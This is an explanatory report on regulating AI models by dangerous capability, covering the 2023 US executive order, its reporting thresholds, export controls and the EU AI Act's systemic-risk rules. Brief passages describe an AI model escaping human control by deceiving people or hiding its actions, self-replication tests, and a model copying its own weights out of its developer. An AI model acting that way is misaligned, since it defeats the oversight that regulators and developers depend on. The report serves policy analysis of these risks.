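# Designating AI models by dangerous capability rather than by user or purpose

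## What does it mean to regulate an AI model by what it can do?

Capability-based designation means placing an AI model in a regulated category because of what it can do, regardless of who uses it or why. The idea is recent. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 created the category "dual-use foundation model" in October 2023, and Executive Order 14409 added "covered frontier model" in June 2026. The European Union's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with systemic risk. AI companies have taken up the idea too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, companies set out what they will do once their models reach some level of dangerous ability.

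Most laws regulate people or their actions rather than objects. Burglary is illegal, for example, but shops can still sell crowbars. States control a few things directly because they are so dangerous, and nerve agents are the usual example. Much of the dispute over capability-based designation is about whether an advanced AI model is more like a crowbar or a nerve agent.

### The technical terms

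A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs and that, in nearly all current systems, learned how to do so from data. It stores what it learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers. The first stage uses the most computation and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the model for particular kinds of work. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations.

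An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. For example, testers might give it a mock computer network and see whether it can break in. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability through better prompts, extra tools or further training. It matters because a low score can result from a weak model or from testers who did not try very hard.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using a model for harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. A jailbreak is a way around them. Rules about capability tend to be based on what the model can do without safeguards. According to NTIA's *Glossary*, a list of definitions from a US telecommunications agency, a model could meet the 2023 order's definition even if users received it with technical safeguards.

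Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and users send requests to the model over the internet. This difference matters for regulation because nobody can recall weights once they are released, and users can remove safeguards much more easily when they have the weights.

### Five places to draw the line

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that exceeds a fixed value gets more scrutiny. According to the report, a regulator can base the threshold on the developer, the cost of building the model, the model's performance, or its impact on the public, such as its number of commercial users. An impact threshold addresses society's dependence on a model more than the model's dangerous abilities.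 Regulators could use any of the other three for dangerous models, and older law offers two more options, the user and the purpose.

Regulation by user restricts a product according to who receives it. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations to which exporters may not ship specified American goods without a licence, and sanctions lists work in much the same way. An exporter may therefore be free to sell a chip to one buyer but barred from selling the same chip to another.

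A rule based on purpose depends on what a thing is for, such as civilian or military use, or lawful or unlawful use. US computer crime law, for example, punishes breaking into a computer without authorisation, whatever tool the intruder used. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 directs the Justice Department to prioritise prosecutions of AI-facilitated cybercrime under existing statutes, including the computer crime law.

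Regulators can decide which AI models a rule covers by the resources used to build the model, by what the finished model can do, or by who built it. The best-known resource threshold is the EU's 10^25 FLOP. Executive Order 14409 uses capability, calling for a classified benchmarking process to determine from a model's cyber abilities whether it is a covered frontier model. California's 2025 *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* looks at the developer, with a "large frontier developer" category for companies that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

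### The purpose test at its strongest

Purpose is the most intuitively appealing of the five. People care about what someone does with a dangerous thing, and a rule about purpose leaves those with permitted purposes free to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty, contains a well-developed version of such a rule.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes. All such chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a purpose the treaty permits and their "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose. The treaty permits four kinds of purpose: peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses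 that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas to control a riot, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the part of the definition about intention the general purpose criterion, and the part about types and quantities the principle of consistency. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an explainer on the disarmament blog The Trench, stresses that prohibition is the default. A state can't avoid the ban by inventing a new poison, because the treaty covers it from the first day without amendment.

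The test is only partly about purpose, because it starts with everything that can poison and then excludes some of those things based on their purpose.

The test works for chemicals largely because of the second condition. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), explains that the check on types and quantities is an objective element that protects against abuse of the element of intent. Anyone can claim a peaceful purpose, but an inspector can weigh the stock. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in inks and also a precursor of mustard agent. An ink maker whose stock roughly matches its output can easily explain it, while a firm with a hundred times as much and no ink to show would struggle to. The treaty builds on this with lists of chemicals, called Schedules, and threshold amounts above which states must make declarations. Inspectors visit the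 declared sites, and a state that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection.

The test gets weaker where quantity is no longer informative. The world produces, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year, and The Trench's explainer concludes that such volumes rule out any inspection scheme. Chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone means to kill with it, and proof of that intent tends to come after an attack. States can also dispute each other's intent. *Chemical Warfare Agents*, from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), notes that governments cannot always agree on whether a programme is defensive or offensive.

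### One model, two users

Suppose a company builds a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let attackers in. A hospital's security team uses it to look for flaws in the patient-record system and patch them, while a criminal group uses it to look for the same flaws so that it can lock the records and demand a ransom.

A rule that restricts access to an AI model by user blocks criminals whom a government has already identified, if they sign up under their own names. Hospitals can still use the model, but so can groups that nobody has listed.

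The appeal of regulating by purpose is that it correctly separates a user who has the network owner's permission from one who does not. But both users send the model some code and ask for its flaws, possibly in identical words, and nothing in the request shows whether the owner gave permission.

A threshold based on training compute treats a model the same way whether a hospital or criminals are using it. It places duties on the developer only if training used enough compute, however good the model is at finding software flaws. A small model that specialises in code could fall below the threshold and still be more dangerous than a larger model above it.

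A capability threshold would catch that small model. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a threshold based on a benchmark for identifying software vulnerabilities, which could pick out models that enable cyberattacks. But this threshold also doesn't distinguish between the two users. If the rule bans the sale of such a model, the hospital loses a tool for patching its systems.

A threshold based on the developer depends on the company's size. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic measures of size. They point out that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built a hugely influential model, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have fairly few employees. They add that a rule based on company size may cover large firms from other industries that are only trying out AI.

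So only the user and purpose lines distinguish the hospital from the criminals, but the other three can be measured earlier. Bommasani and colleagues call the point at which a quantity first becomes measurable its determination time. A developer knows its revenue, and can estimate its training compute, before training starts. It can test capability once the model exists. A user's identity becomes known at the point of access, and the purpose often becomes known only after somebody has done something with the model. An authority that wants to act before any harm occurs cannot wait until then.

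Whether a regulator could make purpose visible earlier, as the treaty does for chemicals, depends on how the model reaches its users. A developer that serves the model remotely can see every request, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It can also do something roughly like the treaty's check on quantities. A hospital has one network to defend, so an account that probes the systems of two hundred unrelated firms in a week looks odd, though a security consultancy with two hundred clients would look just as odd. Criminals can also lie about having permission, or split an attack into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts.

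If a model's weights are public, users can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. Bengio and colleagues note that it can then be difficult to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones, and hosting sites that take a model down cannot delete the copies people have already stored. The principle of consistency cannot separate legitimate from malicious users here either, because one copy is enough for any purpose, copying costs almost nothing, and a hospital's copy is identical to a criminal's.

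The line between civilian and military purposes has the same problem. The Congressional Research Service compares covered frontier models to goods with both civilian and military applications, such as sensors, lasers and avionics. It also describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that directs US national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff. The same industry supplies hospitals and banks, and a single model can both summarise patient notes and look for a way into a foreign ministry's mail server.

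### Trigger and consequence

The hospital was objecting to the consequences of the capability line rather than to the line itself. Every rule of this kind has a trigger, the fact that puts a model in a category, and a consequence, the duty or restriction that then applies. The two can rest on different criteria.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, whether a chemical is banned depends on its purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. Declarations and inspections depend mostly on lists of chemicals and on amounts, and the treaty explicitly says that these lists do not define chemical weapons. Chlorine is on none of the lists, but it is still a weapon when someone releases it to kill. The Trench reports that Russia tends to emphasise the lists over the general purpose criterion, and that this informs its position on chlorine. In effect, that reading treats the lists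 that trigger inspections as if they also defined what is banned.

California's law also uses separate criteria for which models it covers and which developers must have a safety framework. A model is covered if it passes a compute threshold, but only large frontier developers need a framework, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, so that duty depends on revenue. Executive Order 14409 selects models by a test of cyber capability, and what it asks of companies is voluntary. The government requests 30 days to examine a model before it goes to "other trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure companies.

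That second arrangement is directly relevant to the hospital. The trigger applies equally to every user, but the consequence can still favour some of them, by giving vetted defenders the model before the general public. A capability trigger therefore does not require a ban, and many objections to capability lines are objections to one particular consequence.

The consequence of designation also determines how accurate the trigger has to be. Bommasani and colleagues think that training compute, though a flawed measure of risk, may work as an inexpensive first filter for deciding which developers deserve a closer look. Wrongly catching a model is tolerable if its developer only has to file a form and run a few tests, but not if the developer loses the right to sell it.

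### Two tests for a capability line

Bommasani and colleagues cite American law on lead in children's products as an example of a rule that tests the product itself. A laboratory measures the lead, and the limit is 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. The rule depends on the fact that a second laboratory should get about the same result, and that the toy will contain the same amount of lead next year.

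A capability threshold works only if the capability can be measured well enough that parties who distrust each other would accept the result. Evaluation results depend on how testers elicit a model's abilities, so two competent teams can reach different answers about the same model. Who does the measuring also matters. Citing experience with an AI rule in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may fail through "widespread null compliance" when regulated firms decide for themselves whether it covers them.

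The second test is whether the result remains accurate over time. A model can gain ability after its evaluation through further training, new software around it, or more computing power while it works on an answer, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques like these. Thresholds also become outdated. Legal researchers at LawAI argue that a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, but they consider obsolescence inevitable, so they want lawmakers to make definitions quick and easy to update from the start.

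## What was a "dual-use foundation model" under the 2023 US executive order?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it, as happened to this one. The order covered topics from jobs to privacy and created a new category of AI model, the "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" usually describes goods with both civilian and military applications, and a foundation model is a large general model that people can adapt to many tasks.

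The order defined the category by what a model could do, but the accompanying duties depended on how much computation a company used. As a result, the definition and the duties did not always cover the same models.

### The five conditions

Section 3(k) of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a dual-use foundation model by five conditions, all of which a model had to meet. It had to be trained on broad data, such as a large part of the public web, rather than on something narrow like chest X-rays. It had to be a model that "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns by predicting missing pieces of its data, typically the next word in a text, so nobody has to label examples by hand. It also had to have at least "tens of billions" of parameters, or weights, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. These first four conditions describe the sort of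 model behind a general chatbot, and none of them concerns danger.

The danger is all in the fifth condition. The model must show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, to the national economy's security, or to public health or safety. The order gives three examples of how a model might do so:

- It makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
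- It enables powerful cyberattacks because it can automatically find and exploit software flaws in many different targets.
- It can escape human control or oversight by deceiving people or hiding what it does.

The weapons example covers models that help novices, so it excludes one that saves a trained virologist a month of work but doesn't help a novice. However, the words "such as" come before the list of examples, so a model could also qualify in another way, for example by being very good at disrupting payment systems.

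The third example does not require a malicious user. In 2024 NTIA called this risk "as-yet speculative". It thought such harms would probably require abilities beyond those of any system then known, and wider permissions than people were giving AI systems. But it added that users can run open models with more permissions than the developer intended.

Section 3(k) sets no numerical threshold for a "high level" of performance or for "substantially" easier, names no test for either, and gives no official the job of applying one. Two experts could therefore agree on all of a model's test results and still disagree about whether it was a dual-use foundation model.

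### Modified models and safeguards

Two phrases make the fifth condition a test of capability rather than use. The first includes any model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous performance. Developers and users often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on a small, specialised set of examples. A model that is mediocre at hacking when released might become good at it after some fine-tuning on security data, and this phrase would already place it in the category.

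The order doesn't define "easily", which could refer to money, skill, time or all of them. It is also unclear whether it matters who has the weights. Read literally, the phrase is about the model itself, so the same weights would be just as easy to modify whether a company kept them private or published them.

The definition also covers models with safeguards. A model meets it if it could give useful help with nerve agents once its refusals and filters were removed.

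This rule seems to apply only when a model has a dangerous ability and safeguards block access to it. If a developer removed virology papers from the training data and the model never learned the subject, the model would fall outside the weapons example, unless someone could easily teach it what was missing.

Neither phrase mentions who is using the model or why, so the answer is the same for the hospital and the criminals. Safeguards mattered only later, when companies had to describe them in their reports to the government.

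### The numbers that triggered reporting

Section 4.2 required the commerce secretary to collect reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models. The word "potential" is important, because the government wanted to hear about planned models, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The secretary was therefore to write a set of technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the director of national intelligence. Until then, the order set interim numbers. Companies had to report:

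- any model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model whose training took more than 10^23 operations, if the data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA or proteins;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The first threshold, 10^26 operations, is ten times the EU's. The cluster threshold is consistent with it, since a cluster at that threshold running at its full theoretical speed would reach that total in about eleven and a half days, though real clusters are slower. The same cluster would reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes, so that threshold could cover fairly modest projects.

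These triggers omitted the four general conditions and the danger condition. They covered "any model" above the threshold, whatever it could do, so a model could meet the definition but fall below the threshold, or exceed the threshold without meeting the definition. The three models in this table are invented.

| Model | Meets the definition? | Above the reporting number? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General model with 300 billion parameters and 3 × 10^25 operations, excellent at finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes | No |
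| General model with 300 billion parameters and 2 × 10^26 operations, poor at every dangerous task | No | Yes |
| Protein-design model with 8 billion parameters and 2 × 10^23 operations, trained mainly on biological sequences | No | Yes |

The protein model shows that the order's lower compute threshold was aimed at models that its definition mostly leaves out. A model trained mainly on biological sequences has hardly learned from "broad data", and it may well have too few parameters to meet the parameter condition. According to NTIA's *Recommendations*, part of its 2024 study of open-weight models, some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

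The parameter condition also became outdated quickly. NTIA points out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters released after Biden signed the order, beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Only the older model, with 70 billion parameters, was large enough to meet the condition. NTIA also notes that many image and video generators need no more than 10 billion parameters, and that people can make a deepfake video on a personal computer.

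A duty to report plans needs a measure that is available before training starts, so this doesn't make the numbers a mistake. Like Bommasani and colleagues, NTIA accepted operation counts as a rough first step, but it wanted the government to develop definitions that also used training data, measured performance, the number of users and other factors.

The order used the 10^26 threshold in one other place. The commerce secretary was to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models with abilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Until the secretary determined which models had such abilities, any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size described above counted as having them. The order thus used the threshold as a substitute for assessing capability, whereas for domestic reporting the threshold only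 determined who had to file.

### What companies had to report, and under what law

The legal basis for domestic reporting was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president obtain information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, explained its reasoning in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal.

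BIS then had to explain why a law about industrial supply applied to general AI models. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, radar and security software already used AI and would need the strongest models to stay competitive, so the government needed to know how many companies were building them and whether the models were reliable and secure against attack. Its last reason was that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use the models to develop weapons. That danger is the main point of the definition in section 3(k), but BIS presumably put it last because the statute is about the defence industry.

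The choice of statute also helps to explain why the consequence was light. Companies had to give the government information, and section 4.2 did not let it block a training run or a release. The information fell into four groups:

- training that was under way or planned, and how the company protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them;
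- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave, and what the company had done about the results;
- the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help non-state actors with biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. The interim wording did not require companies to run such tests, so a company that had never tested for these abilities would have had nothing to report under this heading.

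### How far reporting got

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have Warn US Government* reported that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the aim was for companies to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data.

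According to the Commerce Department's press release *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. This is the department's own account, without company names or figures. Outsiders can't easily check it, because the Defense Production Act bars publication of such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

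In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It also said that the compute threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". So the order's definition might have covered models already on the market, but the reporting threshold was set for the next generation.

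BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule that same month. Anyone covered would have to report qualifying activities to BIS every quarter, including those planned for the next six months, and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. BIS expected this to take 5,000 hours of work a year across all companies.

The draft repeats the whole definition from section 3(k), including the sentence on safeguards. But the duty to notify applies to "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations", regardless of the model's capabilities. BIS also settled some details that the order had left open. A multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, would count as two operations, and training would include fine-tuning as well as the long first stage. For clusters, BIS raised the connection-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement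 that all the machines be in one data centre. It left the biological models to a separate survey.

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which also cancelled the instruction behind the proposal. By then, the government had conducted one mandatory survey, received the companies' answers, and drawn up a plan for quarterly filings.

### The finding on open weights

NTIA's 2024 study examined dual-use foundation models whose weights are publicly available. The agency found that the evidence about their marginal risk (the risk that open weights add to what people could already do by other means) was not enough to justify restrictions at that time, but it did not rule out future restrictions.

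NTIA argued, in part, that a ban would prevent the government from gathering the evidence it lacked, because researchers, regulators and companies learn about open models by working with them. But NTIA also accepted that restrictions work best before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Evidence about a model's effects is also scarcest before release.

NTIA proposed watching closed models because it considered their abilities a good indicator of what open models would be able to do later. It called the time between the two the "policymaking runway". It recommended that the government keep a list of specific risks, with warning signs, thresholds and possible responses for each. If a closed model showed a worrying ability, officials would have until open models caught up to decide what to do. This plan depends on the runway being long enough and on officials being able to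 use it, and NTIA said that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

### The same number in export control

A week before Biden left office, BIS used the 10^26 figure again, with a much heavier consequence. Its AI Diffusion Rule mainly covered exports of advanced chips but also controlled model weights. Under BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion of Advanced Artificial* (2025), companies would need authorisation to send the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more to a broad set of countries. BIS gave these weights a new entry on its control list, 4E091. The law firm Perkins Coie explains in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* that BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

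The controls also applied to some weights that companies produced abroad with chips made using American technology. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* included models that someone abroad had trained further or modified.

Under the 2023 order, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold had to complete some paperwork. Under the Diffusion Rule, the developer might need a licence to move the model to a data centre in another country. BIS made exceptions that let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries send controlled weights to most places without a licence, so the rule's effect depended partly on who the exporter was.

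BIS also exempted every open-weight model, and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if it was above 10^26 operations, since a licence requirement can't stop the spread of something that anyone can download. But this meant that a company might need permission to send its weights to one foreign data centre, while a company that published the weights of an equally capable model to the whole world would not. Each time a more powerful open model was released, closed models that had fallen behind it would also have dropped out of the controls.

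Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not end the Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that date the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule but left the text of the regulations unchanged, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. The control on model weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months, until a chip rule of November 2026 removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

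## How does the European Union decide that a model poses systemic risk?

The EU's AI Act has outlasted the 2023 US executive order, partly because it is a law that no single official can revoke. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year.

Most of the Act regulates by purpose. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk for AI systems, and the level depends mainly on the use. The Act bans social scoring, for example, and sets heavy requirements for software that scores exams or sorts job applications. The rules for general-purpose models instead apply to the model itself, whatever its users do with it, and the strictest apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model and places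 it on the EU market under its own name, even if it has no office in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

### Three definitions

The category rests on three definitions in the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces.

A general-purpose AI model is one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market. Lawyers were arguing about that exception by autumn 2026.

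The Act sets no numerical threshold for generality, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) do. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

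High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

Systemic risk is a risk specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. It must significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale to the products built on the model. The market effect can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

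Under these definitions, a model that is among the best in the world has high-impact capabilities, whatever it is best at. None of the definitions includes the examples in section 3(k) of the US order, which were weapons, hacking and escape from human control.

The Commission also expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to change as models improve. Regulators therefore don't have to agree on how much hacking skill is dangerous, and the definition can't go out of date as the reference to "tens of billions" of parameters did.

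The drawback is that a model does not necessarily become less dangerous when better models appear. Suppose a model released in 2026 is one of the best in the world and just good enough to find the flaws in a hospital's patient-record system. By 2028 the best models are far better, and a small company releases one that is exactly as good as the 2026 model. It could do the same damage to a hospital that had not patched its software, but on the definition alone it would be outside the category, because it would no longer match the most advanced models.

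### Three ways into the category

Article 51 sets out how a model is classified as posing systemic risk, and Article 52 sets out the procedure. The European Commission publishes both texts on its *Article 51* and *Article 52* pages.

| What puts the model in the category | Who acts first | When the duties begin | How the provider can contest it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical tools, such as benchmarks, show high-impact capabilities | The provider, by notifying the Commission | When the model has the capabilities | Arguments sent with the notification |
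| Training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes high-impact capabilities | The provider, by notifying the Commission | When the total passes 10^25 | Arguments sent with the notification |
| The Commission designates the model as equivalent in capabilities or impact | The Commission, alone or after a formal alert from its scientific panel | When the Commission informs the provider | A request for reassessment, at least six months later |

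The Act's most direct way of designating models by capability is to test them for high-impact capabilities, but the Commission had not specified which tests to use when it issued its guidelines. It noted that, without further legislation, providers had to notify it only if their model passed the compute threshold or if they made a large enough modification to a model already in the category. A provider that trained a highly capable model with 8 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold, therefore had nothing to report, although the model might well have met the definition of a model with systemic risk.

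The compute presumption was meant as a starting point. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time the Act entered into force. The recital also says that the 10^25 threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and that benchmarks should supplement it.

The Commission can make those changes by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the member states' governments object. In a Q&A, it mentions two options, changing the number and adding further thresholds. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" adopt such acts "when necessary", so the Commission judges when they are needed.

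The definition shifts as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold does not change automatically. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2025 might be ordinary by 2028 and still fall under the presumption. Under Article 52, only providers whose models the Commission has designated can request a reassessment. A provider whose model falls under the compute presumption makes its case when it notifies the Commission, which compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time.

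### Designation and the criteria in Annex XIII

Designation lets the Commission add a model that the compute threshold misses. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission must have regard to seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of computation used in training, or substitutes such as its estimated cost, duration or energy consumption;
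- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its adaptability, autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model;
- the number of registered end users.

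Only the fifth criterion directly concerns what the model can do. The first three describe what went into making it. The last two measure how many people and firms use it, which Bommasani and colleagues call an impact threshold. A mediocre model built into the software of 50,000 European companies could meet those two, while a model that excels at hacking but has 40 customers would not. The mediocre model is still worth worrying about, because a fault in it would reach all of those companies at once.

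It is unclear how reach fits with the definition of systemic risk. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model for capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and reach is a ground for designation under Recital 111. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and the Commission relies on that wording when it says that providers can avoid the classification by showing that their models lack such capabilities. If systemic risk exists only where capabilities are high, a provider designated for its user numbers could argue that its model has no systemic risk to assess. The Commission's research centre published an outside study of reach, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues' *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), but a court would have to settle the point.

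### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power for large models in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider must still monitor its compute use during and after training.

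In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it arrived at the number. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A provider whose honest estimate is 9 × 10^24 therefore has no reason to notify, although the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25.

A provider may argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises including details of the architecture, data and training methods. It then considers whether this evidence manifestly calls the presumption into question and how far the model is above the threshold, so the case is easier to make for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than for one at 10^26.

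The Commission says a provider cannot rebut its model's classification by pointing to safeguards, whether in place or planned, because the risk is still there and the provider must keep managing it. The US definition treated safeguards the same way.

A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission may also designate the same model later. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.

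A provider that fails to notify the Commission when required can be fined. The Commission may then designate the model itself, and the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, which could be many months earlier.

### Counting the operations

Under the Act, a model's cumulative compute includes all compute used in activities intended to improve its capabilities before deployment. The Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and give examples.

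The compute count includes the main training run and fine-tuning. It also includes generating synthetic data (training examples written by another model) unless the data is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. When a provider merges the weights of several models, it adds up the compute that went into each.

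Providers may leave out compute used for tests such as red-teaming, for failed experiments, and for research that only taught their staff how to train more efficiently. They may also leave out the compute that trained the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. This omission matters for the threshold because distillation can pass on much of the larger model's ability. Providers must count the compute used to produce the parent's outputs if those outputs are not public, but training the parent usually takes far more.

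The guidelines offer two formulas. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the average share of that speed they achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

In its example, the Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of this in training. At that rate, 10,000 chips would pass 10^25 operations in a little over 23 days.

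The other formula works for many large language models and needs only the number of parameters (P) and the number of training tokens (D), the word fragments that a model reads:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

A model with 300 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens comes to about 2.7 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

### When somebody else changes the model

The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run and to include the provider's later work on the model. A version that the provider fine-tunes from the same run is therefore not a new model, and the duty to assess risk continues throughout the model's life.

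If a company modifies another company's model, the Commission considers it the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of the threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, when the original is a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the limit for such a model must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk.

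The Commission says that few modifications currently meet this test and that the test is mainly meant for the future. It says it uses a relative test because training on a fixed amount of additional data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed compute threshold would treat the two unequally.

But a modification can make a model more dangerous without using much compute. Suppose a group takes an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and uses 10^23 more to teach it to write malware. That is a third of one percent of the original compute, far below the indicative threshold of one third. The US order's definition, by contrast, covered models that were easy to modify in this way. In the EU, the original provider has to consider such modifications in its own risk assessment, at least those it can reasonably foresee. Since the one-third threshold is only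 indicative, the Commission could also argue that a modification below it had significantly changed a model's capabilities or systemic risk.

### The duties, and who defines dangerous

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these requirements unless the model poses systemic risk.

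According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Commission interprets "serious incident" to include cyberattacks related to the model and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company.

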